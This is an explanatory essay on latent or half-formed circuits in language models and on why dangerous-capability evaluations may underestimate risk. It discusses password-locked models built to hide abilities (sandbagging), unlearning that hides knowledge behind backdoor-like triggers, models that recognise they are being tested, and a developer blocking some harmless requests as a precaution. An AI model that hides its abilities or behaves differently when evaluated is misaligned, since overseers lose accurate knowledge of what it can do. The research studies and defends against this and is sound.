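The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue that gives each sign or symptom a code. Ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. Before training, the model gave the right code for 22 terms when it always chose the most likely next token. The researchers also sampled 50 varied answers for each term and called a fact latent if at least one was right. They then trained the model for 20 epochs, or complete passes through the data.

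| | Latent facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Highest rate of learning | 21.1% per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7% per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| Learned after 20 epochs | 98.4% | 69.7% |

Latent facts that appeared in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 epochs to learn on average, and the rest took 3.4. After adjusting for how common each term and code are in the medical literature, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi report a hazard ratio of 2.6 in their text and 2.72 in their results table. On average, an unlearned latent fact was therefore over two and a half times as likely to be learned in a given epoch as another unlearned fact, though this advantage changed during training.

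Part of this result follows from the definition. The model's loss is 4.3 bits if the right code has a probability of 5% and 20 bits if it has a probability of one in a million, so training has less loss to remove in the first case. The sampling test also misses many weakly held facts, because a code with a probability of 1% has only a 39% chance of appearing in 50 samples.

Learning speed is therefore useful for comparing groups of facts, but it can't show whether a single fact was latent, because most of the other facts were learned too and the overall figures imply that only about 8% of the facts were latent. These latent facts are also not examples of a half-formed circuit. The model usually gave other answers, but it sometimes produced the right code, so a route to the output already existed.

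A second experiment comes closer to showing a release. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 gene codes and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. It later answered 5.8% of these correctly at some point, more often when the fact was latent. The training data did not contain these answers, so it cannot have taught them directly. However, the researchers counted a gain if the model answered correctly after any one of 20 epochs, and some initially correct answers became wrong. A few of the gains may be chance changes between answers with similar probabilities.

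### Models that notice an injected concept

Experiments on what researchers call introspective awareness test whether a model can report a change to its own activations. The experimenter adds a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

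In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues looked for the circuit behind this ability, mainly in Gemma3-27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the tuned model detected about 39% of the injections with no false alarms. Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to it, each to particular kinds of change. Together they suppress later features, called gates, that otherwise push the model towards answering "no". When the researchers reset the gates to their values from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

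The base model could not detect injections. It reported one in about 40% of the trials with an injection and in 42.3% of the trials without one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, supervised fine-tuning didn't help. The ability appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Macar and colleagues reproduced this with only 5,000 pairs of answers, after which the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate. When they trained on the preferred answers alone, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false alarm rate. Pairs from any one subject area produced some of the effect, so the ability probably did not come from examples about detecting injections.

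Two interventions then made the tuned model much better at detection. The first removed the direction associated with refusal, on the theory that post-training teaches assistants to deny having thoughts. With a weaker injection than in the main experiment, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, a gain of 53 percentage points that Macar and colleagues summarise as 53%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%, so the net gain was about 46 points.

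The second intervention added a single trained bias vector to the model's activations on every trial. The paper reports a gain of 74.7% on concepts that were not in the training data, with no false alarms. This is most likely in percentage points too, since the paper writes other differences between rates that way. A rise of 74.7 points requires a starting rate of 25.3% or less. The unmodified model did better than that in the main experiment, so the comparison must come from conditions in which detection was harder.

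The bias vector is good evidence that the tuned model already had the information, because the vector is the same whether or not there is an injection and so can't by itself distinguish the two cases. Suppose the internal evidence for an injection is 2 when there is one and 0 when there is none, and the model answers "yes" only above 3. Adding 1.5 to both gives 3.5 and 1.5, and the model now gets both right. The tuned model therefore has a complete circuit with a threshold that is too high. The effect of removing the refusal direction suggests that suppression is part of the reason the threshold is too high. Information in the prompt can also raise detection. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in which an accurate description of how introspection works raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

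In the base model, by contrast, a missing reader is plausible. Macar and colleagues describe the detection circuit as absent from this model, but their measurements show that the main gate still responds to injections, though more weakly. The base model also answers "yes" 42% of the time without an injection, so it lacks the default "no" that the gates produce. It may still have the earlier features that respond to the injection, which would make the circuit half-formed. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that these features respond in the base model and that a simple reader can turn their response into a correct report.

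Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a stricter task as a check in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They inject a concept at one of ten positions or at none, and the model has to name the position or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so no other model has to judge it. Three tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best, so these rates would be lower for ordinary concepts.

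The researchers found 32 attention heads in the middle layers, called gate heads, that influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two router heads in a later layer that influence which position it names. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the router heads' position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads supplied a position.

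This supports the threshold explanation because it shows a model can have the location available and still not report it. The two studies disagree about which components matter. Macar and colleagues found no single important head, and removing whole attention layers had little effect on detection. The difference in tasks may explain this, since naming a position requires the model to move information from that position to the end of the prompt, which only attention can do. Zou and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results don't show whether the base versions lack a reader.

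### A direction taken from another model

A fixed vector can also come from a different model. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose the Master Key hypothesis, that abilities correspond to directions in a model's internal space and that a simple linear transformation can carry such a direction from one model to another.

Unlock needs two versions of a source model, one with the ability and one without it. These can be a post-trained model and its base model, or the same model with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The method runs both versions on a small set of unlabelled questions and averages the difference in activations at each layer. It then fits a linear map from the source model's activations to the target model's, passes the average difference through that map, and adds the result to the target's residual stream while the target answers.

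A step-by-step reasoning direction from Qwen1.5-14B raised Qwen1.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 9.2% to 56.0%. The post-trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.1% when prompted to reason. A mathematics direction from Qwen3-4B-Base raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on a harder test from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of its post-trained version.

The first result is mostly a change in how the model answers. A direction computed from a reasoning prompt's effect makes the target write out its steps without the prompt, and those steps help it reach the answer. The second is more impressive because the larger model gained from a direction taken from a smaller one. In both cases, the directions contain no solutions to the test problems, so the target must do the mathematics with its own weights. Balasubramanian and colleagues likewise found that success depends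 on what the target learned in pretraining, and that the method makes the model favour lines of reasoning already more likely to succeed.

These results show that a direction can select an ability, but they don't show that the direction is the ability. The argument is also partly circular, because Balasubramanian and colleagues define an ability as latent if steering or prompting can bring it out, and as absent if it requires training. By that definition, any ability that Unlock brings out counts as latent, whatever happened inside the model. The method doesn't show whether the direction connected an unused writer, removed a suppressing signal or put the model into a mode it also enters in ordinary use.

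### Small additions and new algorithms

The main objection to measuring the size of the addition is that a small change can add a new algorithm, and a network may need a large change before it can use one it already has. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits into 37 characters of Python. At 8 bits per character, that is 296 bits, less than the 400 or so that a hundred parameters can hold. It can be this short because Python already provides remainders and functions that call themselves. We would still say that someone who typed those 37 characters had added a new algorithm, and fine-tuning might likewise create one by combining components the network already has.

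Releasing an ability that a network already has can also take many examples. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that one demonstration was often enough to restore an ability that researchers had deliberately hidden, but that one multiple-choice test took a few hundred. Repairing the 8-layer network likewise meant teaching the upper layers facts that the lower layers already stored. The online essay *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* argues that the amount of training needed can also depend on how the examples present the material.

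The size of the change needed to produce an ability can depend on the base model as well as the ability. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed LoRA updates after training and looked for the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement. The same datasets needed different amounts of information in different base models, and the ranking of datasets by that amount also changed between models. The size of the improvement did not determine the size of the file. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found a similar dependence. Training on 29 written solutions from a reasoning model restored substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse.

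Compression also shows that the raw size of a change can be misleading. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with correct final answers but worked solutions from other questions. Its GSM8K score fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they heavily compressed the same update, the score rose to 82.9%, higher than before the training. Shrinking part of the update had much of the same effect. The model could still do the mathematics, and most of what the training had added only interfered with it.

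The reply works best when it compares two models. If one model needs a hundred times as much information as another to reach the same performance under the same training, the second probably already had most of what the task requires. The experiment that taught multiplication in advance is an example. But this comparison only measures how much was missing. A model can need very little information whether it has a half-formed circuit, a suppressed ability or a withheld one. It can also need very little to learn Euclid's method if it already has the parts.

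Even a small LoRA update may carry out part of the new computation, because its effect depends on the input. A constant vector is the same for every question, so whatever distinguishes one answer from another has to come from the original weights. The bias vector and the directions from Unlock are therefore better evidence of an existing computation than a small LoRA update would be. Even then, the vector may have activated components that the model does not normally use for the task, as the patch in the three-unit network did.

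## What dangerous-capability evaluations can miss

Before releasing a model, a developer uses dangerous-capability evaluations to judge how much it could help someone cause serious harm. Testers give the model tasks related to that harm and compare its score with a threshold. If the score is well below the threshold, the developer usually treats the risk as low. That conclusion is less reliable if the model has a half-formed circuit, because a little further training could raise the score a lot.

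### From a low score to a low risk

Testers can't have a model carry out the dangerous activity itself, so they choose tasks that stand in for parts of it. They then try to get the model's best performance, since a bad prompt or a refusal can make a capable model score badly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risks. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the few experts needed to develop a new one. On two long biology tasks, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a biology knowledge test, it scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and protects it as if it had.

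Refusals would have lowered some of these scores, so the testers often used an earlier "helpful-only" version without harmlessness safeguards. This version usually had web search, research tools and time to reason in the tests with human participants. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, which Anthropic believes did not change its conclusions much. Removing refusals can reveal an ability that they were hiding, but it does not teach the model to use a half-formed circuit, whose output it computes but never learned to use.

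Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, citing weaknesses that included few novel ideas, poor strategic judgment, and mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. Such a judgment can largely determine a risk rating. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from its models as low, with substantial uncertainty. Its summary listed only one current mitigation for that category, continued monitoring of capabilities, so the rating depended mainly on what the featured model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed unable to do.

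### One weak step in five

Anthropic describes the processes it evaluates as long and prone to failure, often with many bottlenecks. Suppose a task has five necessary steps, and a model succeeds 90% of the time on four of them and 2% of the time on the fifth. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the model completes the task with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.3%

If a repair raises the weak step to 90%, the probability becomes 0.9⁵, or 59%. A model that succeeds 42% of the time on every step gets the same initial score, but gains almost nothing from the same kind of repair:

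| Success on each step | Score on the whole task | Score after raising one of the weakest steps to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 2% | 1.3% | 59% |
| 42% on all five | 1.3% | 2.8% |

The assumption of independence doesn't matter much. Without it, the first model still can't score above 2% before the repair, because it can't complete the whole task more often than it completes its weakest step. After the repair, each step fails 10% of the time, so at most half of the attempts can fail, and the score must be between 50% and 90%.

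The example also assumes the model gets one try at each step. If it could recognise a failure on the weak step and make up to 50 attempts, it would succeed on that step with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, and on the whole task 42% of the time. An evaluation that allows retries can therefore reveal the danger without any training. A person can have the same effect by doing the weak step for the model. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1 on protecting crops, plant specialists noticed a trade-off the model had not mentioned, so tests with human experts may find a risk that automated tests miss.

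The most important assumption in this example is that the weak step is easy to repair without damaging the others. A 2% success rate could come from a half-formed circuit or from a model that lacks the skill entirely, and the calculation is the same in both cases. A step in a real task also uses many circuits, so completing one of them may not raise the step's success rate to 90%. The example shows how serious a wrong inference could be, but not how often evaluators make one.

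Scoring each step separately would at least distinguish the two models in the table, if the scores were accurate. Anthropic did something similar in a biology test with ten cases and five criteria for each. Results count as even a low level of concern only if a model meets every criterion in all ten cases. Mythos 5.1 met all five in one case, although it had the maximum score on two of the criteria. However, Anthropic doubts that the scoring is valid, because it may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not.

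### Abilities hidden on purpose

To test whether an elicitation method works, researchers need a model that has an ability it doesn't show. The 2024 study *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* built such models by fine-tuning them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password, and a single demonstration was often enough.

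Training a password-locked model on problems from one subject usually restored its ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their subject. When Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they could with the password. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

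Without good demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each correct answer. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model seldom produced a correct solution to reward. When they locked a model so that it produced random tokens, there were no correct answers to reward.

Evaluations that train a model on its own best answers can probably miss half-formed circuits. One such method sampled 640 answers per round and trained the model on the best 64. A model that succeeds 1.3% of the time would produce about eight correct answers per round, so the other 56 it trained on would be wrong. That might be enough to start learning. But if the part of the circuit that reads the computed result is missing entirely and the model never succeeds, the method has no correct answers to reward.

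The demonstration results are harder to apply to half-formed circuits. A password-locked model has a complete ability that the right prompt brings out, so training only has to make the model behave as though the password were there. No prompt brings out the ability in a model whose read side is missing. Greenblatt and colleagues define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes the model show it, and they exclude abilities that only fine-tuning could bring out. By that definition, a model with a half-formed circuit does not have the ability.

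"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" studies models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. It acknowledges that these abilities may be unusually easy to recover, because the models had been trained to perform well on the same tasks. In a toy task, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. A half-formed circuit might need even more training, or much less if only one connection is weak. Experiments on password-locked models can't show which, because the circuits in those models already work.

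Later researchers have made the locks stronger. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on an easily unlocked model is evidence of a weak lock rather than a strong elicitation method. It also warns that training a model to hide an ability may destroy the ability, in which case the low score is accurate. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a lock that changes a model's internal representations as well as its answers. To look for the responsible attention heads without the password, the researchers compare the locked model's ordinary run with one in which they write the beginning of the answer, which partly restores the ability.

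These locked models still have the complete ability. To create something closer to a half-formed circuit, researchers could take a model that performs a task well, disable only the attention heads that use an intermediate result, and check that the model still computes that result. They could then ask evaluators who don't know about the change to estimate how much training would restore the ability. A model that deliberately underperforms would also have the ability but withhold it. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no instances of deliberate underperformance.

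### Unlearning that leaves the knowledge in place

Developers can also train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. The usual check is whether the model then fails a test on the subject. In their second case study, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity and found most methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

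The test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, some of the models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter, about the same as guessing. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave the full text of the four answers instead. 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions that the models had answered correctly before unlearning.

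This comparison is suggestive, but a model can sometimes pick out the right answer from its wording alone, and selecting questions that a model once got right favours questions where this works. A model that had never learned the material would be a useful control. The interventions are more convincing. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, restoring a few dozen to their state before unlearning was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction could hardly have supplied the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must still have been in the models.

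The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acted as a trigger that disrupted the internal computation, which Shone and Dunlap compare to a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In other models, the right answer seemed to emerge partway through the layers, and late layers then suppressed it. Neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with one method.

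These models have a suppressed ability, not a half-formed circuit, since removing the interference brings the answers back. But the result shows that a model can score low and still contain the knowledge being tested, even after a developer has trained it specifically to remove that knowledge.

Fine-tuning can expose the same problem without looking inside the model. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from those. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, as 新智元 reports. Since the retraining data did not contain the tested facts, the models must have kept them. More recently, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in 84.3% of tests at best, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft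 Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

Evaluators could also use Deeb and Roger's design for other abilities, by training the model on some parts of a subject and testing it on parts that the training could not have taught. This would show that the model had kept something, but not whether the ability had been suppressed or half-formed.

### What evaluators can see and change

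Outside evaluators can do these tests only if the developer gives them more than a chat window. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model. Each level allows different tests for a half-formed circuit:

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they could learn about a half-formed circuit |
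|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including written reasoning | Whether the model fails, and sometimes at which step |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of answers | Whether the missing information is decodable |
| White-box | Also work with all the activations and weights, and fine-tune the model | Whether the model uses the information, and whether adding a route restores the ability |

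Outside evaluators often have only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to activations helps evaluators find dangerous capabilities that prompts alone would miss. Even seeing the answer probabilities would help evaluators with the five-step task. At a success rate of 1.3%, 100 attempts have a 27% chance of producing no successes. An evaluator who could see the probability of the correct action at the weak step would need far fewer attempts to notice that it was above zero.

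Evaluators also have limited time. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues describe last more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to design their own tests and correct faults in them. Searching for an unknown circuit would probably take at least that long, since the evaluator first has to guess which information might be present.

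The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the level of access to the stakes. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a model with a large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

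Giving evaluators more access creates risks for the developer. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can also make it dangerous, and a competitor can use answer probabilities to learn about the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by letting evaluators run selected tools through a controlled interface without receiving the weights. If that interface allowed them to fine-tune the model and replace its activations, evaluators could run all three tests for a half-formed circuit.

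Another part of Shone and Dunlap's work provides some evidence that internal access helps. They gave an AI auditor 58 small sets of fine-tuned weights, each of which had added a hidden behaviour to a model. The auditor identified the behaviour 40% of the time from outputs alone, 61% when it could also push the model along the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed it, and 75% when it could also read the neurons. The same type of model served as auditor and judge, which may have affected the scores. The auditor also had a much better starting point than it would in a search for an unused circuit, because the behaviours were complete and it had a fine-tuned model to examine.

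Evaluators may come to depend more on this kind of access. Written reasoning is one of the few ways an outside tester can see which step of a task went wrong, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Elicitation and safety margins at Anthropic

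In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues wrote that major AI developers planned to use fine-tuning to elicit dangerous capabilities in their evaluations. Anthropic describes a narrower approach for the biology tests of Mythos 5.1, in which it removed safeguards, added tools and reasoning, and had experts work with the model. These methods test what the model can do with its present weights, not how much its score would rise after training on similar tasks.

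Anthropic leaves safety margins. It applies CB-1 protections to Mythos 5.1 although it isn't certain that the model crossed that threshold. It also restricts some biology research that could be misused, although it judged the model to be below CB-2. In cybersecurity, it blocks some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. These precautions would limit the damage if a score turned out to be too low for any reason, including a half-formed circuit. But they are meant to cover uncertainty about what the model can do now, and they don't show how close it is to doing more.

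A safety margin that accounts for half-formed circuits would have to reflect how much training the model needs to start using them. A developer could fine-tune the model on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and publish the score after each, or report the excess description length. If 10 examples raised a score from 1% to 59%, the original score would offer little reassurance, even though it was well below a threshold of 50%.

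How much a half-formed circuit matters depends on who can train the model. Users of a closed model can't change its weights, so they can't complete the circuit unless the developer offers fine-tuning. A prompt or a tool may sometimes work around the gap, though. If the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune the model, so the relevant evaluation score is the one after fine-tuning.

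Developers may also repair a weak step while making ordinary improvements to a model. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1's initial plans were too optimistic and that it presented some guesses as established figures. Anthropic writes that it is working on remedies. It also cites poor technical calibration as one of the weaknesses that keep the model below CB-2, so work meant to make the model more useful could remove part of the reason for the low rating.

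Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and considers the trend in their scores as well as the final result. The trend is more useful if an ability grows steadily than if the score jumps when the last part of a circuit forms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

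The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November followed a similar pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants thought the task could not be finished in 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found pervasive failures of judgment. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the CB-2 threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have put it above. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden improvement in advance. Without a stated score, outsiders cannot tell how much margin Anthropic has left for such an improvement.

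### Whether anyone has found a dangerous one

There seems to be no published evaluation that has identified a half-formed dangerous mechanism in a deployed model.

The closest existing practice is an audit of Mythos 5.2 that uses tools to read the model's internal states. As cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means a state, such as awareness of being tested, is connected to a particular choice by the model. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the state is present but "not connected to anything ...". For test awareness, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

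The scale distinguishes states the model uses from states that are only present, but it scores unused states in the same range as weak evidence, and the published figure counts only scores above that range. The scale also measures how the model regards its situation, not whether the model has part of a dangerous skill. An auditor could adapt the scale by scoring unused states separately and checking each one with an intervention.

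Half-formed circuits can be expected in dangerous subjects mainly because developers have good reason not to train models on dangerous tasks. A model may still learn many relevant facts from ordinary text. Without examples that require it to combine them, it may never build the circuit that would do so, like the models that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on single facts. Skills that are rare in the training data may also fail to develop because more common skills take up the attention heads they need.

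The components that combine information, however, may not be specific to a subject. A model that learns to chain facts in harmless biology may be able to use the same attention heads for dangerous facts, in which case an evaluation would already detect the ability. A model that writes out its reasoning can also bypass many missing connections. A circuit spends little time half-formed when the training data strongly favour it.

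The weaknesses that Anthropic reports, poor strategic judgment and a shortage of new ideas, affect many steps of a task, so they don't look like the result of a single missing connection. Repairing them may take a great deal of training. Deployed models probably contain some unused information about dangerous subjects, as they do about other subjects, but a single half-formed circuit is less likely to be all that keeps a model's score low on a long and difficult task. A weak step that moderate training could improve is a more plausible cause, and an evaluation of the model's present weights would also miss that potential improvement.

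## Finding unused mechanisms before they show in behaviour

Fine-tuning can reveal a half-formed circuit, but only by completing it. To find one earlier, a researcher has to look for information that doesn't affect the model's output. But most methods for finding circuits work backwards from a behaviour in the output, such as naming the right person at the end of a sentence, to the components that produced it.

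Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits of neurons in this way. They use gradient attribution, which in its simplest form multiplies a component's activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. In the two-weight network, the writer's activation is w·x and the output is r·w·x, so the rate is r:

score of the writer = w·x·r

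If the reader is missing, r is 0, so the writer's score is also 0, however strongly the writer fires. Ablation and path patching miss the writer too, because changing it doesn't change the output.

A search for unused mechanisms has to start either from the activations, to see what information is there, or from the weights, to see what is connected to what. Listing the components that a prediction doesn't need would not help much, because that is most of the model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with the design of GPT-2 Small and found that eight components were enough to produce a prediction at a given position, with every other neuron and attention channel there set to zero. Few of those others are likely to be half-formed circuits, because three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the state it received,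 which Oskin interprets as moving and organising information.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which applies the final readout early, misses information that later layers would first have converted into another form. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds an estimate of that conversion. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they compute

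J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same token or a later one. The average is over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. The norm step rescales the vector, and W_U is the table of vocabulary vectors. The result ranks words by how much a state would, on average, raise the model's chance of producing them, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the top words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

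A Jacobian from a single prompt would show only how the state affects that prompt's output, while the average also picks up uses in other contexts. Suppose a writer adds (8, 6, 0) to the stream, as in the river example, and a later component reads along (0.8, 0.6, 0) and adds the result to the score for "water". Before rescaling, the lens gives "water" a score of 10 if that component is active in every context, and 0.1 if it is active in 1% of them. If no such component exists, the score is 0, provided the writer's vector is at right angles to the vocabulary vector for "water".

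The lens therefore can't show information that no part of the model reads. It can show information that the model uses for other tasks but not for the one at hand. This may be the more common case, since training often produces a component that writes information because another task requires it. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens's vectors connect more broadly to the model's weights than other vectors do, both upstream and downstream. The lens is thus better at finding information that many components read than information that few do.

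The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, developed an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor results. In preliminary tests, it more reliably showed the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. It may be no better at finding unused information, because a group it mostly discards could be the one in which a rarely active component reads that information.

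### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words without depending on its output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

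An accurate reconstruction has to include everything in the activation, so in principle a description can mention information that no later layer reads. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases where the model treated its situation as a test without writing this in its answer.

However, the reward favours information that accounts for a large part of the activation. If a writer's signal makes up 1% of the variation, a reconstruction from a description that omits it can still capture the other 99%. Training may also never have connected such a faint signal to a reader.

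The verbalizer can also make the opposite mistake, because it is itself a language model and may work out something that the original model did not. If an activation represents Nikola Tesla and the question of his age at death, the verbalizer could add "86" from its own knowledge. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. For a half-formed circuit, one such check would be to train a probe for the number 86 on the original activations and compare its results with those from earlier layers.

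### Information that attention gathers on demand

A search also has to cover the right token positions and layers, since a model may move information only when a task requires it. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gave Qwen3.6-27B passages in different languages, each followed by one of several instructions. One asked which language the passage was in. Another asked for the number that a table assigned to that language, for example 7 for Spanish. A control asked a yes-or-no question that didn't depend on the language. Every prompt included the table because it contained the language's name, and printing the name in only some prompts would have inflated the main effect by 26%.

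A single linear probe at the answer position identified the language in all of these versions. It was right 57.5% of the time in the control and 80.8% when the prompt asked for the language, compared with at most 9.0% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The model had therefore moved some information about the language to that position even when it was useless for the task.

The J-lens ranked the language higher when the task required it, although the model was equally accurate on the table and control questions. To find where this difference arose, Mazaheri replaced activations at the answer position with ones from a passage in another language and applied the lens three to five layers later. At layer 39 of 64, the replacement had at least 17 times as much effect as at any layer before the middle range where the model gathers the information. Attention accounted for most of this effect.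 The attention output at layer 39 had 16.5 times as much effect when the model had to look up the number as in the control.

Starting at layer 36, these replacements could also change the answer to the number the table gave for the other passage's language. At that layer, the model gave this number 11 percentage points more often than it gave each of the other wrong answers. The later layers were evidently applying the table to the inserted language.

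In the control version, the model encodes the text's language in a decodable form but doesn't use it for the task, so a researcher who tested only that version might conclude that the model has no mechanism for reading it. The other versions show that the mechanism exists and that the instruction activates it. Researchers looking for half-formed circuits therefore need to test many different instructions on the same text before concluding that a piece of information is unused.

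Mazaheri also found that a concept's rank in the lens is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. Three components changed the rank by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Layer 39 no longer stood out clearly when rank was expressed as a percentile, a scale on which first and twenty-fifth place in a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens differ by only 0.0001.

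### Connections that exist by accident

Weights seem to offer more direct evidence of a missing reader, because a researcher can calculate the dot product between any writer's vector and any reader's. But a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles, and many unrelated features are connected. Anthropic's researchers call these connections interference weights, which they define as interactions between interpretable components that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

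*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measures interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a stream of 256 numbers. The researchers represented the feed-forward layer as 4,096 learned features, then calculated about 331 million connections, called virtual weights, among tokens, positions, features and output words. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output word supported the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

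To tell useful connections from accidents, they measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a)

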